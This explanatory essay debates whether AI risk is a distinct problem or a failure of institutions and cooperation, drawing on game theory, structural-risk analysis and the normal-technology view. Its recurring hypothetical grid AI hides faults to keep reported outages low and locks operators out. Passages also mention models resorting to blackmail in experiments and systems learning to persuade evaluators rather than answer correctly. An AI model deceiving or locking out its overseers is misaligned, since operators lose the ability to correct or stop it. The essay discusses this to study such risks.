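# Whether AI risk is a distinct problem or one more failure of human cooperation and institutions

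## What the question asks

Since the early 2020s, many researchers, company heads and governments have treated advanced artificial intelligence as a possible source of catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener voiced this worry before the technology existed, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues recall in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments to which more than 100 experts contributed. Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, and some think the worst versions implausible. They also disagree about what kind of problem it would be. Some think it would be a familiar human failure, caused by reckless decisions, weak regulators and rivals who cannot agree to slow down. Others think machines that pursue their own goals are a new problem, and that even a world with excellent institutions would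 have to learn how to control them. Which view a government accepts affects how it divides a fixed AI safety budget between inspectors, diplomats and laboratories.

The two diagnoses can fit the same facts. Suppose a company sells an AI system that balances supply and demand on the electricity grids of several countries. The company trained it to keep reported outages low. After release, the system starts to hide faults from the grid operators because this keeps the reported number low, and it locks the operators out when they try to take back manual control. The grids fail one after another, engineers need weeks to restart them, and thousands of people die.

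Suppose two investigators report on a disaster caused by an AI system. One writes that the system pursued an aim nobody intended and escaped correction. The other writes that the company's testers had asked for three more months, but the directors decided to ship after a rival announced a launch date. Both are right. The testers might well have found the fault if they had been given the time, and the rush would have done no harm if there had been no fault to find. Since the disaster needed both, arguing over its "real" cause has little point until someone says what they want the answer for.

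### Three questions in one word

Someone who calls AI risk "distinct" may be answering any of three questions:

- What causes the danger?
- What would prevent it?
- Who should study it?

An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Drivers' mistakes cause many road deaths, and engineers have prevented many with seat belts and crumple zones, which don't make anyone a better driver. Similarly, even if the directors' haste were the whole cause of the grid disaster, a test that reliably exposed hidden faults would have stopped the release, and inventing such a test is technical work. A regulator can require the test only once somebody knows how to build it. Conversely, the danger might lie entirely in the machine, and the best remedy might still be a treaty not to build it.

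Grietzer (2024), writing for the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation, shows how someone can trace AI risk to human institutions and still want a partly technical remedy. The institute's founder, Peter Eckersley, saw dangerous AI as a radical extension of the harm that markets and corporations already do when they optimise for the wrong thing. Yet Grietzer calls for technical safety engineering as well as institutional reform, partly because a corporation can pass its profit motive to a machine only if the machine is at least minimally controllable, and nobody can take that for granted.

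Who should study the danger is a separate question. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that even someone who traces the danger to ordinary human frailty may need research on extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter most. A danger with an old cause can therefore require a new field of study. Existing fields can also cover part of what a new technology raises. Nuclear weapons rested on new physics, but an economist, Thomas Schelling, wrote one of the standard works on deterrence.

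### The basic terms

A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of worldwide harm from any source, such as war, pandemics, climate change or AI, whether or not humanity would recover. *Existential risks* are the gravest of these. They are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove.

Writers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. Swoboda and colleagues, who would reserve "existential" for extinction, found that writers on both sides of the debate use it interchangeably with "catastrophic". This causes misunderstandings, because a sceptic who denies that AI could end humanity may still accept that it could kill hundreds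 of millions of people. The difference also matters for policy, since a society can learn from a catastrophe it survives.

*Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it arises. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, as the grid company did. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A system may also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, so going to that place worked as well as seeking the coin. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

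*Alignment research* is technical work on making AI systems pursue the intended aims and checking that they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) divides the development of trustworthy systems into specifying a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. Much of alignment research fits under these headings. Many people use the word "alignment" far more broadly. Grietzer counts six problems called "the alignment problem", including preventing a takeover by AI agents, making systems perform assigned tasks well, and securing good long-run outcomes for society. Someone who means the last of these will naturally think that alignment includes politics.

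*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that matter. It differs from misalignment, because people can simply switch off many misaligned systems, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that plain malfunctions could lead to loss of control even if researchers had solved alignment. They also found no agreed definition. Some definitions imply that people could hardly ever regain control, while others leave that open. They propose a scale with three levels. "Deviation" is harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control is great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent disaster, such as extinction. The grid failure would be bounded, because it does terrible harm but ends after some weeks.

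According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. People create that environment when they decide where to install a system and what to let it access, so human choices are part of the standard account of loss of control, even among those who worry most about the machine. In a slower variant, *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people on whom these depend, which can happen without any system defying anyone.

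One remedy, *nonproliferation*, is to keep a dangerous capability in few hands by restricting who may build, release or obtain it. Another, *resilience*, is a society's capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from any source. Manual controls that no software can override would have given grid operators some resilience.

### Why rivals may fail to hold back

The directors in the grid story shipped early because a rival might have shipped first. Their predicament is a standard one in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Companies A and B each decide whether to be careful or to rush. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

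| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. They both rush and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both being careful.

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher tried out a game of this form on colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make it easier to follow. It is the starkest kind of *collective-action problem*, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Among AI developers and states, it takes the form of *race dynamics*, the pressure to cut safety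 or move faster because the others might. Armstrong and colleagues were the first to model these dynamics formally.

Now suppose that buyers won't buy a rushed system when a careful one is on sale. A company that rushes alone then gets 2 instead of 4. The other payoffs stay the same, because buyers have no careful system to choose when both companies rush. A now does better to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better to rush if B rushes (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, or stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, both careful or both rushing, and each company will be careful if it is sure enough that the other will be.

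*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) calculates how confident A must be that B will be careful for A to do better by being careful too. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 3*p* to A. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, so rushing is better by exactly 1 however much A trusts B. In the assurance game, rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so being careful is better once *p* is above one half. If mutual rushing were worth only 0.5 to each, that threshold would fall to one third.

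The two games need different remedies. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, A gains by rushing even if inspectors can prove that B is being careful, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with fines. In an assurance game, that proof may be all A needs. Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap* to argue that the United States and China could hold back from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if each could verify that the other was holding back too. They assume that both governments are rational, well informed and care above all about survival.

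A two-by-two table simplifies a good deal. Real companies can be more or less careful, and may cut safety without meaning to. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other later.

The payoffs also depend partly on how dangerous the AI is, which matters more for the dispute about diagnosis. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both rush earn 2 each per round, and two careful players earn 1 each. Leaving aside the risk of disaster, rushing is better for both, so they have no collective-action problem. Mutual care becomes the better policy only when a player who always rushes has more than about a 13% chance of losing everything. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find something similar in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models two states.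 As the cost of losing control rises, a race can turn into an assurance game and then into a game in which each state does best to pause. They add that governments act on the cost they perceive. If that is right, technical research on how dangerous the systems are could change what rivals want to do, and the problem of human cooperation is hard to separate from the problem of dangerous AI, even in theory.

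### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts used to sort the risks from AI into two categories. *Misuse* is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An *accident* occurs when an AI system behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third category, *structure*, meaning the incentives and surroundings that shape technology and that technology shapes in turn. A *structural risk* is a risk of harm from incentives and the way a society or market is arranged, with no single accident or malicious user behind it.

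Zwetsloot and Dafoe added the third category because the two older ones tend to draw attention only to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed, and policy then aims at that step too. Their historical example is the railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war that few had wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

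Their other example resembles the grid story but is real. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineering might have helped, and different incentives would have too.

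A follow-up post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so the same event can be both an accident and a structural failure. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". A reader objected that "accident" puts too little blame on the engineers, and preferred the law's scale of intent, recklessness, negligence and true accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word doesn't rule out blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Grey and Segerie make misalignment a separate category, alongside misuse and "systemic" risk, and treat races as an amplifier of all three.

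That last change matters because "accident" covers both a car that misreads the road and a system that conceals its faults and locks out its operators. Much of the argument over whether AI risk is distinct is about whether the second is just a worse version of the first.

### Five views

Some writers hold that AI mainly amplifies existing faults in human institutions, so repairing those institutions matters most. Others expect ordinary policy to manage AI as it managed earlier technologies, by adapting as the harms become clear. A third group sees the main danger in competition between firms and states, which could push even careful people into reckless choices. A fourth group treats AI as one of several catastrophic risks that humans have created, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and looks for shared causes and remedies. A fifth group sees AI as a new kind of problem, because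 a capable machine with aims of its own could resist correction, and people could have good institutions and still not know how to prevent that.

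## The view that AI amplifies faults already present in human institutions

Two groups of writers have made this case. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, expect AI to push institutions to a breaking point, but the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi distrust grand forecasts and would rather study what AI is doing to governments and markets now. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as the latest stage of an industrial revolution that began two centuries ago. Both groups think that people who fear a machine with goals of its own are mostly worried about the wrong thing.

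### Shocks from outside and instability from within

Didier Sornette has long studied the origins of crises. An *exogenous* shock comes from outside a system, as when an earthquake causes a stock market to fall. *Endogenous* instability builds up inside a system until it collapses under a small disturbance that would once have had no effect.

Sornette could measure this in his earlier work. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* compares the Amazon sales of two books. One jumped from a rank in the 2,000s to number 6 in less than twelve hours after the New York Times recommended it. The other climbed slowly by word of mouth and sank about as slowly. In his model, each buyer prompts *n* further buyers on average. One purchase then leads to 1 + *n* + *n*² + … purchases in all, which equals 1/(1 − *n*) if *n* is below 1. That is 2 purchases if *n* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it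 is 0.99. Once *n* passes 1, the chain can grow without limit. The same newspaper article can therefore have a small effect or a very large one, depending on how readily readers influence each other.

The model also predicts that sales fall faster after a shock from outside (an exogenous peak) than after a slow build-up (an endogenous one), because the build-up has already spread through more of the network. Sornette and his collaborators found both patterns among about 140 bestsellers. Their curves imply that ten days after an exogenous peak, sales are about a fifth of their level on the first day, compared with two fifths after an endogenous peak. In *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets*, Johansen and Sornette sorted 49 extreme market falls by looking for a telltale pattern in prices beforehand. They classed 25 as endogenous and 22 as exogenous, and linked the other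 two to a long decline in Japan.

Sornette and colleagues class AI as both an exogenous and an endogenous risk. For a single firm or state, a leap in AI can be an external shock, such as a wave of automated cyberattacks that its defences cannot handle. For civilisation as a whole, they class AI as endogenous because people make it from human data for human purposes, and because the researchers expect it to aggravate old conflicts more than it creates new ones. They apply the same reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting human text. That text includes threats and extortion as well as favours and fair trades. On this account, models that resort to blackmail in experiments are reproducing what people often do when they have leverage and few other options.

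The label "endogenous" doesn't show that AI risk comes from faults in human institutions, because anything people build is endogenous to civilisation in this sense, including a machine that acquired a goal nobody wanted and resisted every attempt to correct it. The AI paper also has no equivalent of the sales curves, so readers can't check the classification against data. And some unwanted goals don't come from the human record. The agent that went to the coin's old spot learned to go there from the layout of its training levels, not from human greed or bad institutions.

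### Why slowness may have kept the peace

People have always wanted incompatible things, such as economic growth and a healthy environment, or national sovereignty and global rules. The more important claim Sornette and colleagues make is that societies survived these contradictions largely because friction slowed their effects. A bad policy often took decades to do its damage, usually in one region, and people could undo at least part of it. AI speeds up decisions and ties economies, governments and armies more closely together, so the contradictions may cause a crisis before institutions can adapt.

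One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to the report by the two US market regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell about $4 billion of stock-index futures, which are contracts that track share prices. The program based its selling speed on trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. The futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and share prices fell with them. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, their price steadied and soon began to recover, though some individual shares traded at absurd prices for several more minutes.

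Each program did roughly what its owner had set it to do, and the damage came from the way the programs interacted. Both the cause and the remedy, a brief delay, fit the amplification view well. But the delay helped because the programs could not trade around it. A system like the one in the grid disaster, which hid faults and locked out its operators, might get around a pause too.

Sornette and colleagues make seven recommendations:

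1. Regulate how companies deploy AI, with liability rules, audits, competition law and limits on the speed of deployment, instead of trying to make models moral.
2. Make developers disclose which kinds of human relationship a model has learned to favour (sharing, hierarchy, equal exchange or market pricing) and which behaviours they have suppressed.
3. Design institutions for surprises, with overlapping authorities, stress tests and ways to pause deployment.
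4. Keep friction where it is useful. Require delays or several approvals before AI makes decisions with large or irreversible effects, and separate the people who develop a model from those who deploy it.
5. Develop early-warning signs of tipping points, such as a growing concentration of power.
6. Spread access to AI widely, but don't assume that this will equalise power, since well-organised groups will exploit it better.
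7. Let institutions adapt along with the technology, and build barriers so that a breakdown in finance, say, doesn't spread to government.

A financial regulator would recognise most of this list, but the second and fifth items depend on tools that don't exist yet. Finding out what a model has learned about coercion, and when it will act on it, is very close to what alignment researchers already do. So the view that the danger lies in institutions still implies a need for some research on AI systems themselves.

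American courts are one of the few places where anyone has measured whether AI is removing friction in practice. Drafting a legal complaint used to be hard enough to deter many people who had no lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before the release of ChatGPT to 16.94% after it. The share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, and grew by about 3 a year afterwards. These figures don't prove that AI caused the rise. In a smaller sample, however, about 14% of freely written complaints showed signs of AI drafting beyond what the same test picked up in older ones, and most of the growth was gradual, which fits people slowly discovering a new tool.

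The courts are still functioning, and total filings rose by only 2.9%, though judges now have more amateur complaints to read. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others. The difficulty of drafting a complaint kept out weak claims, but it is hard to defend because it also kept out people with good claims who couldn't afford a lawyer.

### What Arrow's theorem does and does not prove

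Sornette and colleagues also argue that nobody can align AI with humanity's best interests, because humanity has no coherent set of interests. They support this claim with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of some options into one ranking for society. He wanted the rule to work whatever rankings people have, and to give a complete ranking that never goes round in a circle. If everyone prefers A to B, society should too. And society's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recounts, Arrow proved that only a dictatorship satisfies all of this, meaning a rule under which one person's preferences always win. (The proof requires at least three options.)

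Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three citizens rank three policies on advanced AI:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ban it | License it | Leave it free |
| Ben | License it | Leave it free | Ban it |
| Chloe | Leave it free | Ban it | License it |

Ana and Chloe prefer a ban to licensing. Ana and Ben prefer licensing to leaving AI unregulated. Ben and Chloe prefer leaving it unregulated to a ban. No policy is the majority's favourite, because each loses to another by two votes to one.

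If we add a fourth option, human extinction, all three rank it last, and so does majority voting. So does every rule that meets Arrow's conditions, because one of them requires society to follow a unanimous preference. Sornette and colleagues concede that people share the aim of survival, but they call it a "negative constraint" that offers no help with trade-offs. That's true, but people who worry about existential risk are mostly asking for a negative constraint.

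The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If people can report how strongly they feel, and those reports are comparable between people, the proof no longer applies. Majority voting also avoids going in circles when everybody's views fit on one scale from strict to lax and each person likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Chloe doesn't fit this pattern because she prefers both extremes to the middle.

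Other writers have drawn more modest conclusions from Arrow's theorem. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that there is no unique voting rule for training AI on many people's feedback while treating them equally. This is a problem for a company that has to decide whose ratings count. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, discusses letting a democratic process settle the matter. People will then have endorsed the result, even though it may not be uniquely correct.

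None of this applies to the grid company, which knew it didn't want its system to lock out the operators. Arrow's theorem also has nothing to do with speed. His conditions conflict in a village meeting just as they do in a world full of AI, so the theorem can't explain why AI would make disagreement more dangerous. The argument about friction has to explain that, and it requires only that people disagree, so Sornette and colleagues could drop Arrow's theorem and lose very little.

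### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi start from a different question, which is how people with limited minds run societies of millions. Their answer is *social technologies*, systematic ways of reorganising relationships among people, such as markets, bureaucracies and democracy. Each relies on *coarse-grainings*, simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated reality and discard the rest. A price is a coarse-graining of everything that went into making a product, and a census category is a coarse-graining of the people in it.

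Some people can get rich at others' expense by exploiting the details that a coarse-graining, or simplified description, leaves out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell the whole lot at the higher grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the trick lay in a technical-looking system of categories.

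On this view, a large language model is a simplified summary of an enormous body of text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The applicant is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters went into the training data, though they seem to be dealing with a machine. Developers fit such models to do well on average, so the models do worst on rare or new cases, and may do so without warning.

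Farrell and Shalizi use this to criticise the common hope that AI will carry out government leaders' orders faithfully where human officials distort them. Much of an official's work is weighing aims that have no common measure. The War Production Board, which managed American industry in the Second World War, had to trade military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could determine how. Officials at the bottom also know things that leaders don't, so some of the slack that looks like inefficiency lets them adapt a bad order to local conditions. This helps decide which friction is worth keeping, a question that Sornette and colleagues leave rather open. A delay is more likely to be worthwhile if someone uses it to bring in knowledge that the people giving the orders lack.

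One example cited for the amplification view comes from Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. This is strong evidence for the view because it shows that an institution acting on a false summary can cause a catastrophe without computers. A government that relied on AI for its summaries could repeat the mistake faster and in more of the areas it controls.

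Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to game AI-written assessments much as they gamed statistics. They make a "hesitant bet" that AI will leave bureaucracy harder to control than enthusiasts hope and critics fear. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell adds that people have long lived among vast, inhuman systems such as markets and bureaucracies. He argues that these systems can crush people without intending to, and that they seem less monstrous than AI only because they are familiar.

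### Are large models agents in the making?

If a language model is a kind of library or market, the fear that it will turn on its makers looks confused. Farrell and Shalizi argue that it is a "category error" to expect large models to become agents with motives of their own. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models differ fundamentally from intelligent agents and that "scaling", meaning more data and computing power, would not change this. They accepted that an artificial system could in principle become an agent one day.

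In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) describes language models as probability models of text. Telling one to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. In his view, the models lack even the goals of a thermostat, and fearing them makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. He has not softened this view since, and in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2026) he calls generative AI "mechanized/prosthetic tradition".

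The systems, however, have changed a good deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview from January 2026, gives a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR, the organisation behind the measure, has since reported that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Carrigan, who also wants social scientists to study AI, reported in *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (2026), after two weeks with such tools, that they can conceive and carry out projects with minimal instructions.

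A thermostat has a goal in a modest sense, because it measures the temperature and acts to close the gap between that and the setting. A model that writes a single reply doesn't obviously do anything similar. But developers now run models in loops, where the system writes a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass. The loop as a whole closes a gap as a thermostat does, whether or not the model inside it has a goal. Developers also now reward models for finishing tasks as well as for predicting text, which favours whatever gets the task done, including moves that no human author wrote down. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

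So the claim that large models would remain nothing like agents despite scaling and further development now looks wrong. The narrower claim that the models have no motives of their own still stands. Time horizons don't refute it, since they measure how long a task would take a person, and people set the tasks. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research by Hägele and colleagues suggesting that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If that holds for future systems, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong aim.

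But a system can do harm without having motives. By Farrell's own account, markets and bureaucracies have none and still destroy people's livelihoods. Other writers go further and treat corporations as misaligned agents. A system that reliably removes whatever blocks its task, including an operator's attempt to stop it, is dangerous whether or not it has motives. The term "social technology" usefully describes where a model's knowledge comes from and who gains from it, but it doesn't help an engineer determine whether the model will stop when someone tries to shut it down.

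### When more of the same becomes something else

On the amplification view, AI makes old problems worse, but enough amplification could still produce something new. In the bookshop model, raising *n* from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the average chain from 2 purchases to 2.5. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lengthens the chain from 10 to 100, and past 1 there is no limit. If friction is what keeps *n* down in markets and governments, removing it bit by bit would have little effect for a long time and then a very large one. Sornette and colleagues accept this when they write of a "phase transition", the physicists' term for a change like water freezing.

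That would be a difference in kind in how societies behave, even if every conflict behind it were old. It would also weaken a reassuring historical precedent. Farrell and colleagues point out that earlier social technologies acquired institutions to restrain them, such as libel law for print, or deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for finance. People had to fight for these, and in finance they won them only after the crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed. Societies can learn this way only if they have time between failures. Someone who accepts the friction argument should therefore be less willing to wait for harm before regulating, and in this respect is closer to people who fear the machines than to people who trust gradual adaptation.

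It is unclear whether any threshold is near. Sornette and colleagues expect a global transition around 2050, give or take 20 years, but they base the date on long-run trends in population, the economy and technology, not on measurements of AI's effects. Friction also doesn't disappear by itself. An exchange can build in trading pauses, a court can insist on its own forms, and officials who game an AI's reports will slow things down without meaning to. To find out which way the balance is moving, researchers would have to measure how far a single disturbance spreads through courts, banks and ministries, as Sornette did for bestsellers, and whether that distance is growing.

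## The view that ordinary policy can manage AI as it managed earlier technologies

Sornette and colleagues fear that AI is gradually removing the delays that give societies time to correct their mistakes. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect most of those delays to last. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) is the best-known statement of the view that AI does not need its own politics.

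When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it will change the economy over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, despite their large effects, and Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Like Farrell and Shalizi, who call AI a social technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will largely determine what it does.

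### From a new capability to a changed society

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of a technology into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. People and firms then decide to use the products, and use spreads as workplaces, habits and laws adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention but may do little to speed up the later stages.

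Proponents of this view use electricity as their model case. The benefits of electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly. Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero,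 a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times.

Widely cited figures on the spread of AI can also make its use look more extensive than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

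*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital takes years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones today. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

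Such surveys count a lawyer who asks one question a month as a user, so they don't settle the point about working hours. But they show that staff can bypass the committees meant to slow adoption. Hours of use are also a poor guide to risk. An official may spend ten minutes getting a chatbot to draft a policy that could affect millions of people.

The AI Futures Project also argues that its scenario requires rapid adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, but not by hospitals or factories. AI companies have every reason to use their own products, and they already do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some top researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Rapid adoption by AI companies is the most damaging objection to the argument from slow diffusion, because these companies face few of the obstacles that slowed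 the electrification of factories.

The two sides also disagree about why machines took so long to learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months, some after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The AI Futures Project therefore attributes the delay to machines' need for vast amounts of data, and sees no reason why that need should stay so large. A reader of the reply, who has taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that beginners steer correctly in ways nobody has taught them. They may be relying on evolved skills rather than learning from only a few examples.

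Neither side's argument applies to every kind of knowledge. A machine that could learn from very little data would probably need less time to learn to drive. But if a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a trial has to run for five years to detect them, however clever the researchers are.

### Safety races as a market failure

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI companies may compete by cutting safety, but they regard this as an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and garment makers all once did the same. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge whether products and workplaces were safe, so careless firms could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. Regulators ended this kind of competition by using inspections, liability and labelling to make firms bear that cost themselves.

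The prisoner's dilemma between companies A and B shows how this works. Suppose a regulator fines any company that rushes, lowering its payoff by 2 points. If B is careful, A now gets 3 by being careful and only 2 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and −1 by rushing. Being careful is now better for A whatever B does, so A no longer needs to trust B.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is the self-driving car. Waymo, the most cautious of four large American developers, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit. Tesla, which critics accused of testing on its customers, was facing lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results, and that regulators contributed by keeping the power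 to revoke a licence.

Four self-driving car companies are a small sample, and Uber's unit was reportedly at risk of closure even before its fatal crash in 2018. Car safety is also unusually easy to regulate, because everyone soon knows whose car crashed and the damage is confined to the crash site. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case that went worse. TikTok pushed its competitors towards feeds driven by recommendation algorithms, researchers still dispute how much harm these feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

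In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the essay, summarizes this part of it as the claim that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. That is a fair description of meatpacking and coal mining. But it is reassuring only if society can survive the chaos, as it could with steamboats, because unsafe steamboats could not have killed everyone.

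Narayanan and Kapoor expect less of a race between countries, because a government that tolerates unsafe AI will mostly harm its own citizens. They compare AI to nuclear power, which set off no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. But their analysis excludes military AI, which the AI Futures Project considers the main reason for a race. The Project argues that armed forces buy their AI from the same companies that serve civilians, so a government that wants the best weapons will hesitate to slow those companies down.

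### Defences outside the model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence against misuse, because a model often can't tell which requests are harmful. For example, a criminal who wants an employee's password may ask it to summarise some public profiles and then write a friendly email, just as a marketing department might.

People who hold this view would put the main defences where attacks arrive. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. To prevent biological attacks, they would check who is buying dangerous materials. They don't oppose alignment research, which has made chatbots less offensive and deters casual criminals, but they don't want to depend on it.

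They would handle misaligned systems similarly, with methods engineers already use. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can raise an alarm when it behaves oddly. Designers can make its actions reversible, or build it to fall back to a safe state when something goes wrong. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires. The grid company could have let its system adjust the flow of power without letting it change who could log in. The system would still have pursued a low number of reported outages, but it could not have locked the operators out.

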